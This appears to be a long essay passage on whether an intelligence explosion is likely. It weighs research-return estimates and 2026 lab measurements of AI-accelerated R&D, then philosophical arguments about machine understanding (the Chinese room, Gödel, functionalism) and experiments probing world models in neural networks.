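Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in 2020 that research in many fields needs ever more effort to progress at the same rate. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as it had in the early 1970s. Critics of the intelligence explosion often cite this result, but it doesn't by itself establish that φ + λ is below 1.

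When a technology grows at a steady rate, each doubling of research labour produces λ/(1 − φ) doublings of the technology. If φ is below 1, this ratio exceeds 1 exactly when φ + λ exceeds 1. An 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings, and transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the same four decades, so each doubling of research labour produced about five doublings of transistor counts. Ideas did get harder to find, but far too slowly to stop the feedback if better chips had supplied the research labour. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that each doubling of research labour produced about a third of a doubling in the productivity of the whole US economy, well below the threshold of 1.

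The chip figure probably overstates the case for an intelligence explosion. Chip designers benefited from advances in optics, materials and software that other people paid for, and doubling the number of transistors does not necessarily double the amount of research they can do. For AI, the most relevant figure is the return to research on algorithms. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated this return for several kinds of software in 2024 and got values both above and below 1.

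### Experiments need computing and time

AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments, and a thousand extra researchers would have to share the same chips. If AI does the thinking faster but computing power stays fixed, progress speeds up by less than the thinking does. People who have studied the leading laboratories disagree widely about how much less.

METR (2026) guessed in a July note that making researchers about 3.5 times as productive would double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that doubling progress would take around a fivefold gain, and attributes a figure of about eightfold to a model by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The post also disputes Anthropic's estimate of about fortyfold, roughly ten times the fourfold gain the company had observed with its Mythos model. These figures don't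 all define labour in quite the same way. Still, if a speed-up of x doubles progress while computing stays fixed, then λ = ln 2 / ln x, and each estimate implies a minimum φ for an explosion.

| Estimate | Labour speed-up that doubles progress | Implied λ | φ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 3.5 | 0.55 | above 0.45 |
| Redwood Research | 5 | 0.43 | above 0.57 |
| AI Futures Project | 8 | 0.33 | above 0.67 |
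| Anthropic | 40 | 0.19 | above 0.81 |

At Anthropic's figure, past discoveries would have to make new ones much easier for the loop to take off. The table may even make takeoff look too easy, because it holds λ constant, which is right only if extra thinking can always replace some experiments. If it can't, λ shrinks as labour grows.

One reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on TasteVal. Another is that computing won't stay fixed, since revenue from more capable AI pays for more chips. But a training run also takes time. A LessWrong comment by gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs. A laboratory can shorten a run with more chips or better algorithms, but not by thinking faster while it is under way.

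Any step that still needs a person also limits the whole process. If 90 per cent of the work becomes 100 times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes only about nine times as fast. Programmers call this Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the slow step became human review of code that Claude had written.

### Whether intelligence can keep rising as one quantity

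The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that intelligence would grow as fast as the things that produce it. In chess, for example, exponentially increasing computing power has produced only a roughly steady rise in programs' ratings. Similarly, on the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built for language models, a model gains a fixed number of points each time its training computation grows by a given factor.

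How much this matters depends on the scale. Every 400 points on the chess scale multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in odds. Chalmers similarly pointed out that any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds can almost certainly be rescaled, perhaps logarithmically, into one on which it fails. The feedback depends on how much useful research a machine does, which a rating doesn't measure directly.

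Intelligence may also not be a single quantity. Chalmers accepts this possibility and revises the argument so that it doesn't depend on intelligence being one. His version requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can create still better ones. Improving that ability must also improve others that people care about, such as doing science. He says it is an open question how many others would improve. The results of 2026 suggest that these abilities are only loosely linked, because models improved rapidly at coding and mathematics while METR still found them worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Machines could therefore make themselves much better at software while their other abilities lag far behind.

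### Whether people would let it run

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was that people or machines might choose not to build the next generation. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might prevent an explosion, they generally agreed that it would not, because it would fear a foreign power producing one first.

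In 2026 AI companies began to discuss slowing down. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading developers to coordinate a slower pace (Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed tracking how well models predict text and using the results to set shared safety standards (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Each company published internal measurements to support its proposal, and those measurements are now some of the best evidence on whether a feedback loop has started.

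### What the laboratories measured in 2026

According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Wheatley explains that an AI that leads makes consequential decisions, such as which direction to take the research, while one that collaborates leaves them to people. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so the figure could contain errors that the models share.

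Even if the 26 per cent figure is accurate, it measures how much of the work Claude did, not how much faster the work went. If Claude did that share instantly and had no effect on the rest, all the work together would go about 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with work that people lead, which could raise the gain well above that.

The amount of code written is an even weaker guide to speed. METR's July note suggests that AI may write more than twice as much code as a person for the same function, and that nobody would have bothered to write some of it before.

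METR then tried to measure the speed itself by spending eleven weeks at Anthropic, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that means Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

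Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration in AI development, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is the strongest evidence that AI now speeds up its own development. Outsiders can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

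A doubled rate doesn't rule out a loop that fades. In the worked example above, A reaches 1.23 after one year when φ + λ is 1.5, and 1.21 when it is 0.5. METR's confidence interval is far too wide to reveal a difference that small. The two cases differ clearly only after several years, and spending on computing will probably keep changing during that time too.

Progress can also speed up for reasons other than self-improvement. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capability index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers began to rely on reinforcement learning and models that reason at length. This new method's effect on the index was about as large as the one METR found at Anthropic.

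Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that the company's internal capability index had risen steadily. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and organisational investment. However, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains.

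The two statements may conflict less than they seem to, because the October report is about the rate of progress, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about what produced it. AI could be doing a large share of the work while overall progress stays steady, if research is getting harder. A steady rate despite a large AI contribution would fit a φ + λ of about 1 or less, or a contribution too recent to show up in the index. The October report is better evidence on speed, since it is based on measurements and the interview gives no figure.

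The sharpest change is in OpenAI's data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 of the company's models, all tested on the same unseen sample of its own code. The loss, which is lower when a model predicts better, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gives to the right fragment of code now rises by about 17 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent before.

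Loss measures only the first stage of training. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, like the Claude Sonnet models, had roughly the same loss but different capability scores, 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. The reverse happened in 2026, when loss broke its trend but two broad capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December that tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use longer answers.

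The data also don't identify the cause of the faster fall. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up the first stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with more computing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together, which fits that timing. If gw is right, the steep fall should end once OpenAI has used up the backlog of research. If AI's own research is causing the fall, it should stay steep in the models of 2027, even if computing doesn't increase to match.

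## The argument that computers follow instructions without understanding

Many people doubt that a computer could have any intelligence of its own, because it only carries out instructions. They may mean that it can't do anything its programmers haven't already worked out, or that it doesn't understand what it is doing. Trained networks are good evidence against the claim about programmers, but they barely weaken the claim about understanding.

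### Lovelace's objection and Turing's answers

The claim that computers do only what programmers tell them to do is older than electronic computers. In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), the English mathematician Ada Lovelace described the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She warned readers not to expect too much of it, writing that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

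Turing (1950) answered several versions of this objection. One version holds that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow out of what they were taught. Another holds that a machine can never surprise anyone. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought this second version rested on a mistaken assumption, common among philosophers and mathematicians, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

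Surprise is a weak test, since dice are surprising too. Turing's better answer was that a machine could learn. He guessed that a program able to play his imitation game would need up to a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits a day, so sixty people working at his speed would take fifty years. He proposed instead writing a much simpler program, comparable to a child's mind, and teaching it. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", and Turing remarked that Lovelace's description would then sound strange.

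Turing also addressed the apparent paradox that a machine could change its rules by learning even though fixed rules determine everything it does. He answered that the fixed rules govern how the machine revises other, temporary rules. He compared the fixed rules to the United States Constitution, under which legislators can keep changing the law.

### Which instructions a trained network follows

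Today's networks fit Turing's description closely. A typical unit in a simple network calculates

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are signals from other units, the w's are weights and b is an adjustable number. The program instructs the computer to multiply, add, replace any negative result with zero and pass the answer on. Those instructions are the same whether the network recognises cats or translates Chinese, and only the numbers differ. Training sets the numbers. No line of the program gives the Chinese word for "hamburger" or explains how to answer a question about one.

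A language model does execute instructions, but those instructions are about arithmetic and learning. Turing distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, from laws of behaviour, such as squeaking when pinched. People can follow a rule of conduct knowingly, while a law of behaviour describes what their bodies do. The arithmetic in a network is more like a law of behaviour, because it determines every answer but is not a rule for how to answer.

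An OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's conjecture about unit distances is enough to defeat Lovelace's objection as a limit on what machines can do. OpenAI's engineers did not know how to disprove the conjecture, so they could not have ordered the model to do it step by step. Somebody could still credit the mathematicians whose work the model learned from, but human mathematicians learn from their predecessors too.

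None of this shows that the model understood the problem. A clerk could do the same arithmetic with a pencil without knowing what language the text was in. GPT-3 performs roughly two operations for each of its 175 billion weights to produce a word fragment, so at one operation a second the clerk would need about 11,000 years to produce one.

### The Chinese room

John Searle, who taught philosophy at Berkeley and died in 2025, built his argument on a clerk of this kind. He aimed it at programs by Roger Schank at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but Schank's program could use general information about restaurants to answer that he didn't. Searle used the name "strong AI" for the view that such a program literally understands the story and explains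 how people understand it. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with several batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and recognises the symbols only by their shapes, but a set of rules in English tells him which symbols to hand back in response to others. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call what he hands back the answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also receives stories and questions in English, and to the people outside his answers in both languages look equally good, but he understands only the English. Since a computer following the same rules has nothing that he lacks, Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

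In 1984 Searle restated the argument as a set of premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives in roughly this form:

1. Programs consist purely of syntax, which means rules for handling symbols by their form.
2. Minds have semantics, which means that thoughts are about something.
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same thing as semantics nor enough to produce it.
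4. Therefore, no program by itself is enough to produce a mind.

The story of the room is there to support the claim that syntax is not enough.

Critics object to the words "by itself". The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that a program on a shelf can't even add, and that only a running program causes anything. Chalmers made the point with a parody: recipes are syntax, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't be enough to make a cake.

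Searle had already given an answer in his 1980 paper. He accepts that a running program causes things, but says that, as a program, it can cause only its own next step. Any other effect, he argues, depends on what the machine is made of, and the same program could run on water pipes, or on a roll of toilet paper and a pile of stones. Critics respond that all these machines would share an organised pattern of causes and effects, which might be what produces meaning. The premises don't settle whether it does. Someone who thinks the pattern is enough will reject the third premise, and only the Chinese room story could change their mind.

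### The systems reply

Many of Searle's critics agree that the man in the room understands no Chinese, but say he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the notes and the stock of symbols, and that the system as a whole understands. In *Letter from Hans Moravec*, Moravec (1999) estimated that a person would need about 50,000 years of rote work to produce each second of intelligent conversation. He located the understanding in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper, so Searle would not find it by examining his own mind.

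Searle answered that the man could memorise everything, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know which Chinese word meant "hamburger". Searle also thought the reply would attribute understanding to things nobody thinks have it, such as his stomach, which processes information at some level of description.

But a man who memorised the program might end up with two minds. The philosopher David Cole asks what would happen if somebody asked the man personal questions in Chinese, such as how tall he is or what he had for breakfast. The answers would come from the program's data and would not be Searle's. If the program could also converse in Korean, with different memories and opinions, that would be evidence of another mind. Jack Copeland adds that parts of a person can do things the person can't. For example, people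 who have never learned any algebra may have brain circuits that solve equations for catching a ball.

This seems enough to show that Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't prove that nobody in the system understands it, but it doesn't show that anybody does. The only evidence for a second mind is the quality of the answers, and Searle and his critics disagree about whether good answers are sufficient evidence.

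### The robot reply

Perhaps the program lacks understanding because it has had no contact with hamburgers. A computer in a robot body could see them, pick them up and learn what people call them, and its symbols might then refer to real things.

Searle first points out that the robot reply adds causal links to the world, and so gives up the idea that thinking is only symbol manipulation. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from a television camera, and some that he hands back move the robot's arms and legs, but he doesn't know this and sees them only as more symbols.

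The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that Searle had tested only one connection between symbols and the world, which ran through a man who didn't know what he was doing, and had concluded that no connection could work. In the same period, many philosophers of language came to believe that words get their meaning partly from causal links to things outside the speaker's head. On such a theory, a robot's internal state could represent hamburgers if hamburgers regularly caused that state and the state guided what the robot did with them, whether or not the robot was aware of the link.

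The robot reply is fairly strong if "understanding" means having internal states that represent the world, but much weaker if it means consciously grasping a meaning. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks symbols need grounding in the senses, but he argues that a robot with grounded symbols might still lack the feeling of understanding.

### The brain-simulator reply

The reply that matters most for copying people involves a program that reproduces the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain as that person reads a story and answers questions about it. The program doesn't use information about restaurants. On this view, if the speaker understands the story, the program must too, because it goes through the same steps.

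Searle found this odd coming from supporters of AI, who had claimed that people could understand the mind without studying the brain. He then replaced the symbols in the room with water pipes. Each connection between pipes stands for a synapse, and the man follows his English rules to open and close the valves. After the right sequence of "firings", a Chinese answer comes out. Searle thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and absurd to say that the two together do. He says the program is "simulating the wrong things about the brain" because it reproduces the order in which neurons fire but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

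In the original room, Searle could consult his own mind and report that he understood nothing. Nobody can report what it is like to be a system of pipes, so he now relies instead on the intuition that plumbing doesn't think. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz appealed to a similar intuition about three centuries ago, when he imagined walking into a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill and finding only parts pushing one another. A visitor to an enlarged human brain would likewise find only cells releasing chemicals. If the intuition were reliable, it would show that brains don't understand either.

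Searle can reply that people know brains understand because they have brains themselves. That is a good reason to believe brains understand, but it isn't evidence that the pipes don't. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland gave a similar example in 1990. Someone who waves a magnet in a dark room produces electromagnetic waves, but they oscillate far too slowly to be visible. It would be a mistake to conclude that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. Picturing a man turning valves might mislead people in the same way about what 86 billion neurons do at full speed.

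In a brain, one neuron's spike acts directly on the next neuron, whereas in Searle's example of the water pipes, a man looks up each step and turns the valve himself. An ordinary computer is closer to Searle's man, because a processor fetches the numbers that describe a neuron, updates them and stores them again. On a neuromorphic chip, a physical circuit can stand for each neuron and send signals to other circuits. This difference is decisive in some theories of consciousness. According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, a conventional computer would have almost no consciousness even while it ran a perfect simulation of a brain, but a machine with brain-like physical connections might have a good deal. Searle would ask whether either machine's materials have the right causal powers.

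He never identified those powers. He compared understanding to photosynthesis, and said it was an empirical question whether some other chemistry could produce understanding. His argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion about emulated brains than the one he draws. If it is sound, running the right program doesn't guarantee understanding, but the computer running it might still understand, since nobody knows which features of a brain produce understanding or whether a chip could share them.

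Behaviour won't settle whether a machine understands. Searle considered a robot with a simulated brain that acted just like a person, and agreed that anyone who met it would reasonably credit it with a mind. He would stop doing so if he learned that a program explained its behaviour. Friends of an emulated person would be in the same position, since both sides in this dispute would expect the emulation to insist that it understood them.

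### Searle against Kurzweil

Searle applied these ideas to Kurzweil's forecasts in "I Married a Computer", an April 1999 review of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books. He accepted, for the sake of argument, all of Kurzweil's predictions about the growth of computing power and what computers would do with it, but argued that they gave no reason to expect conscious machines.

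Much of the review is about Deep Blue, which had beaten Kasparov on 11 May 1997 by two wins to one, with three draws, as the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997) reported. Searle explains that from each position, the machine followed possible moves and replies about twelve levels deep. A scoring function that reportedly used about 8,000 factors gave each final position a number, and the machine worked backwards to find the move that led to the best one. Searle says that while Kasparov was thinking about chess, Deep Blue was handling symbols that could just as well have stood for dance steps, and that Kasparov's real opponents were the engineers who programmed it.

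The two men then disagreed about what the book says. In a letter that The New York Review of Books printed that May, Kurzweil denied using Deep Blue as evidence of superior intelligence. He said he had discussed it to show how differently people and the machines of the time played chess. Searle replied by quoting a passage in which Deep Blue "was indeed thinking through the implications of each move", while Kasparov had little time to think. Kurzweil had hedged that sentence by beginning it with "One could say", but he had entertained the idea that Searle attributed to him.

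Newer chess programs weaken part of Searle's case. Around the time of the match, The Independent suggested that neural networks might lead to programs that played in a more human way and learned from their mistakes. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules, played millions of games against itself and became stronger than the best conventional program. Nobody wrote its scoring function, so it is much harder to argue that its opponents are really playing against its engineers. Searle's main point still stands, though. He had already argued that neural networks make no difference, because a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a network can. A man in a room could follow AlphaZero's arithmetic without knowing that it was about chess.

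Searle and Kurzweil disagreed more deeply about simulation. Searle wrote that nobody expects a computer model of the stomach to digest a pizza, and that it is just as wrong to expect a computer model of the brain to be conscious. Kurzweil answered that a properly designed artificial stomach could digest one. He said he was proposing a "functionally equivalent" re-creation of the brain's causal powers rather than a mere simulation, and compared it to the implants that already help people with deafness and Parkinson's disease.

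Searle replied that "functionally equivalent" is ambiguous. A pocket calculator is equivalent to a person if the function is to give the right sum, but not if it is to think consciously about numbers. Kurzweil's stomach example supports Searle, because an artificial stomach would need to break down real food and so would not be a program. But the example also shows that a replacement organ needn't consist of living cells, as Searle agreed. Searle accepts in his review that a machine with a different chemistry might be conscious, although Kurzweil had accused him of believing that nothing can be conscious without squirting neurotransmitters.

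They still disagree about whether understanding is more like digestion or more like arithmetic. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but a discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* on the forum LessWrong points out that a simulated calculator really does add, and that people can play games on a simulated console. If thinking is a kind of computation, then a computer that simulates thinking is also thinking.

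In his review, Searle says that even a calculator's electrical changes count as adding only because people interpret them that way. In 1990 he had gone further and claimed that, under some interpretation, the molecules in a wall could be running a word processor. Ned Block and others replied that a real computer must also be able to give correct outputs for inputs it never receives. If somebody had pressed 3 instead of 2, the calculator would have shown a different total, and nothing similar is true of the wall. That seems right, so computation is more objective than Searle allowed. It doesn't follow that conscious understanding is a kind of computation, and Kurzweil offered little evidence that it is. He says in his letter that objective measurement can't penetrate subjective experience, which makes it hard to see how anyone could confirm his forecast of conscious machines.

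Kurzweil also argued that Searle contradicts himself. In his view, a system that didn't understand Chinese could not answer questions convincingly, because a competent interrogator would soon expose it. If "understand" means using concepts correctly, Kurzweil is right by definition, but Searle meant something else by the word.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue that people can do some mathematics that no computer can, which is a bolder claim than Searle's.

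Their argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Take any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, where "consistent" means that F never proves a contradiction. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that in effect says

G: "F does not prove G"

If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G. A consistent F therefore can't prove G, which is what G states, so G is true. Lucas argued in 1961 that a machine which produces theorems by fixed rules is equivalent to a system like F. A person can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, but the machine can never prove it. He concluded that since the same holds for every machine, no machine is equivalent to a human mind. Penrose developed the argument in two books, starting in 1989, and concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can imitate.

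The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, is that the person has shown only this:

If F is consistent, then G is true.

F can prove that as well. To assert G itself, the person has to know that F is consistent. That may be reasonable for a simple system, but a system that could prove everything a mathematician can would be enormously complicated, and nobody could be sure that it was consistent. Penrose answers that mathematicians can see that their own methods of proof are sound. But Gottlob Frege thought the principles of his logical system were secure until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

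Turing had anticipated the argument in 1950, using his own theorem about questions that a given machine can't answer correctly. He remarked that people had asserted, without proof, that the human mind has no such limits. People often give wrong answers too, and a person who finds a question that one machine can't answer correctly hasn't beaten all machines, because another machine might answer it.

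Unlike Searle's argument, Penrose's makes a claim about performance, so results count as evidence. The mathematical results of 2026 don't strictly refute it, since it requires only that people can see some truths that machines can't. But if mathematical insight depended on something no computer could do, it would be surprising for a program to settle a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since 1946.

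### Functionalism and biological naturalism

The two sides in the dispute over the Chinese room hold different views of what a mind is. Functionalists think a state is pain because of its causal role, meaning that damage usually causes it and it causes distress and avoidance. On this view, an alien with no neurons could be in pain.

The main difficulty is that some strange things could play the same roles. In 1978 Block imagined the population of China phoning one another in the pattern in which a brain's neurons fire. If the pattern is all that matters, the country might feel a pain that no citizen feels. The Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov had published a similar story in 1961, in which 1,400 people in a stadium pass binary numbers to their neighbours and learn the next day that they have translated a Portuguese sentence. Cole reverses the thought experiment by imagining that each of his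 own neurons is conscious. The neurons would find it hard to believe that together they produce a person who understands English, even though they do. Intuitions about what large systems can feel or understand therefore look unreliable.

Searle's own view, biological naturalism, is that brain processes cause consciousness much as other organs cause digestion or lactation. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, gives a more detailed version in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He thinks biases lead people to expect consciousness in AI, and he rejects the assumption that computation is enough to produce it. On his account, consciousness depends on being a living organism. He considers conscious AI unlikely if AI keeps developing as it is now, but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things.

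Seth draws on the idea that a brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive, including those from inside the body, and acts to keep the body within the limits it needs to survive. A language model has no body to keep alive. He also questions whether anyone can separate what the brain computes from what it physically is. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, which introduces an interview with Seth, gives the example of neurons that interact with metabolism, so that a complete simulation of the brain would have to include metabolism. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, that would take about ten million times as much computing as reproducing spikes alone. If consciousness depends on being alive, even simulating metabolism would not produce it, just as simulating a stomach does not digest food.

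Seth's view improves on Searle's because it proposes what the brain's special powers might be, which researchers can investigate and critics can dispute. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, considers the view indispensable for a balanced science of AI consciousness but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. For example, a robot could regulate its temperature and battery charge, and break down permanently if it failed to do so. Seth would then need to explain why regulating a battery isn't enough for consciousness when regulating blood sugar is.

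Functionalists argue from evolution that anything that behaves exactly like a person must have understanding. Natural selection acts only on what creatures do, so it could not have favoured understanding if creatures without it could behave in the same way. This argument is weaker than it looks, because conscious understanding may have been the way neurons could produce such behaviour, even if chips can produce it differently. Selection likewise gave birds flapping wings, although aircraft fly without them.

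No experiment has settled the question for either view. Everyone agrees that living human brains are conscious, but they have both the functional organisation and the biology. To find out which matters, researchers would need a system with only one of them and an independent way to tell whether it is conscious. The usual proposal is to gradually replace a person's neurons with chips and ask what would change, but so far that is only a thought experiment.

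### What follows for the forecasts

Searle's Chinese room argument can't show that machines will fail at anything, because he begins by supposing that the room gives perfect answers. In his review of Kurzweil, he allows that a chess program has "more intelligence" than a person if that means only that it produces better results, but he denies that it has any mental life. Similarly, Nautilus quotes Seth as saying in an interview that consciousness and intelligence are very different things.

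Even if Searle is right, his argument therefore does not refute Good's forecast. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture is correct whether or not OpenAI's model understood what a distance is, because its correctness depends on its steps, which mathematicians checked. An intelligence explosion likewise requires only that machines produce designs that work.

People who predict that machines will fail at some task because they don't understand it need a different argument. Searle's colleague Hubert Dreyfus offered one in a 1965 report and then in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), arguing that human skill depends on intuition and on background know-how that nobody can write down as explicit rules. This was a forecast about what machines could do, and it was largely right about programs with hand-written rules. Training avoids much of the difficulty because nobody has to write the rules down.

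Searle's argument does challenge forecasts about minds. Kurzweil used "spiritual machines" to mean conscious ones, and he expected people to survive as software. Switching off such a copy might kill someone if functionalism is true. But if biological naturalism is true, the copy might have no experiences, and nobody could tell by talking to it.

Searle also denied that a computer's symbols represent anything beyond what people use them to represent. That claim is easier to investigate than the one about consciousness, because researchers can examine a network's internal workings. A network that learned only from text or lists of moves might contain nothing but associations between symbols, or it might have built an internal model of the things they describe.

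## What experiments show about understanding in today's models

People who doubt that language models understand anything often say that the models only recombine text. That claim is too vague to test, because almost any output recombines something. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a testable version.

### The octopus argument

In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it becomes good at predicting what each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them.

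Bender and Koller expected the octopus to make small talk undetected. It would fail when the remaining islander wrote that a bear was chasing her and asked how to defend herself with some sticks, because it would not know what a bear or a stick is. They concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which they defined as the link between words and what a speaker intends to convey.

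They gave the bear message to OpenAI's GPT-2, and its replies were useless. It also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", which they argued was beyond any model that learns only from text. But within months GPT-3, which also learned only from text, correctly answered all the two-digit additions in OpenAI's test and 80 per cent of the three-digit ones. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model was not simply looking up answers.

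The claim about meaning is harder to test. Bender and Koller could reply that the internet is full of advice about bears, which a model can pass on without knowing what a bear is. Models of 2026 are also a poor test of learning from form alone, because developers train them on text, images and tasks with checked answers. Small networks trained only on symbols allow a cleaner test, because researchers can look inside them for representations of what the symbols describe.

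### A board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on lists of moves from about 20 million random games. Each move was one of 60 labels, such as "A4". The training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board, and the network's only task was to predict a legal next move. After training, about one in 10,000 of its predictions was illegal. It did almost as well when it was trained on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves and tested only on games that began with that move, so it had not simply memorised games.

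Li and colleagues looked for a board in the network's internal activity by training a probe, a second small network that predicts from that activity whether each square is empty, black or white. The probe misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent when it was given the activity of an untrained network.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues also intervened. They altered the network's activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed, then let the network continue. Its predictions then mostly matched the legal moves on the altered board, with an average of about 0.1 errors per position, compared with 2.7 without the intervention. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence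 Models*, later found that a much simpler probe is enough if it is trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white.

The intervention is the best evidence here against the claim that such networks learn only which symbols tend to follow which. But Othello is a favourable case. The list of moves completely determines the board, so the symbols contained everything the network needed, whereas no amount of text determines the taste of a coconut in the same way.

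The network's internal board may also be incomplete. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks use this board when they learn something new. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network on 100 labelled examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network of the same general type as Li's scored 0.70, and an identical network with no Othello training scored 0.71. The trained networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, as if they had stored only enough of the board to predict a move.

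However, learning to predict Othello moves did teach a network something about the board that it could reuse. In the same study, Vafa and colleagues trained networks to report which colour had more discs. The network that had already learned to predict moves was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the one without that earlier training.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on planets. They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each recorded as a list of positions. Its predictions of later positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means an exact match. The positions came from Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between a planet and its sun is

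F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the network had learned anything like this law, they gave it some true forces, trained it to predict the rest, and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't even contain the distance. When a simple program received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

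They also tried three general language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, but wasn't told that these ten numbers were forces. The models' guesses for the remaining positions were mostly poor, although all three can recite Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems.

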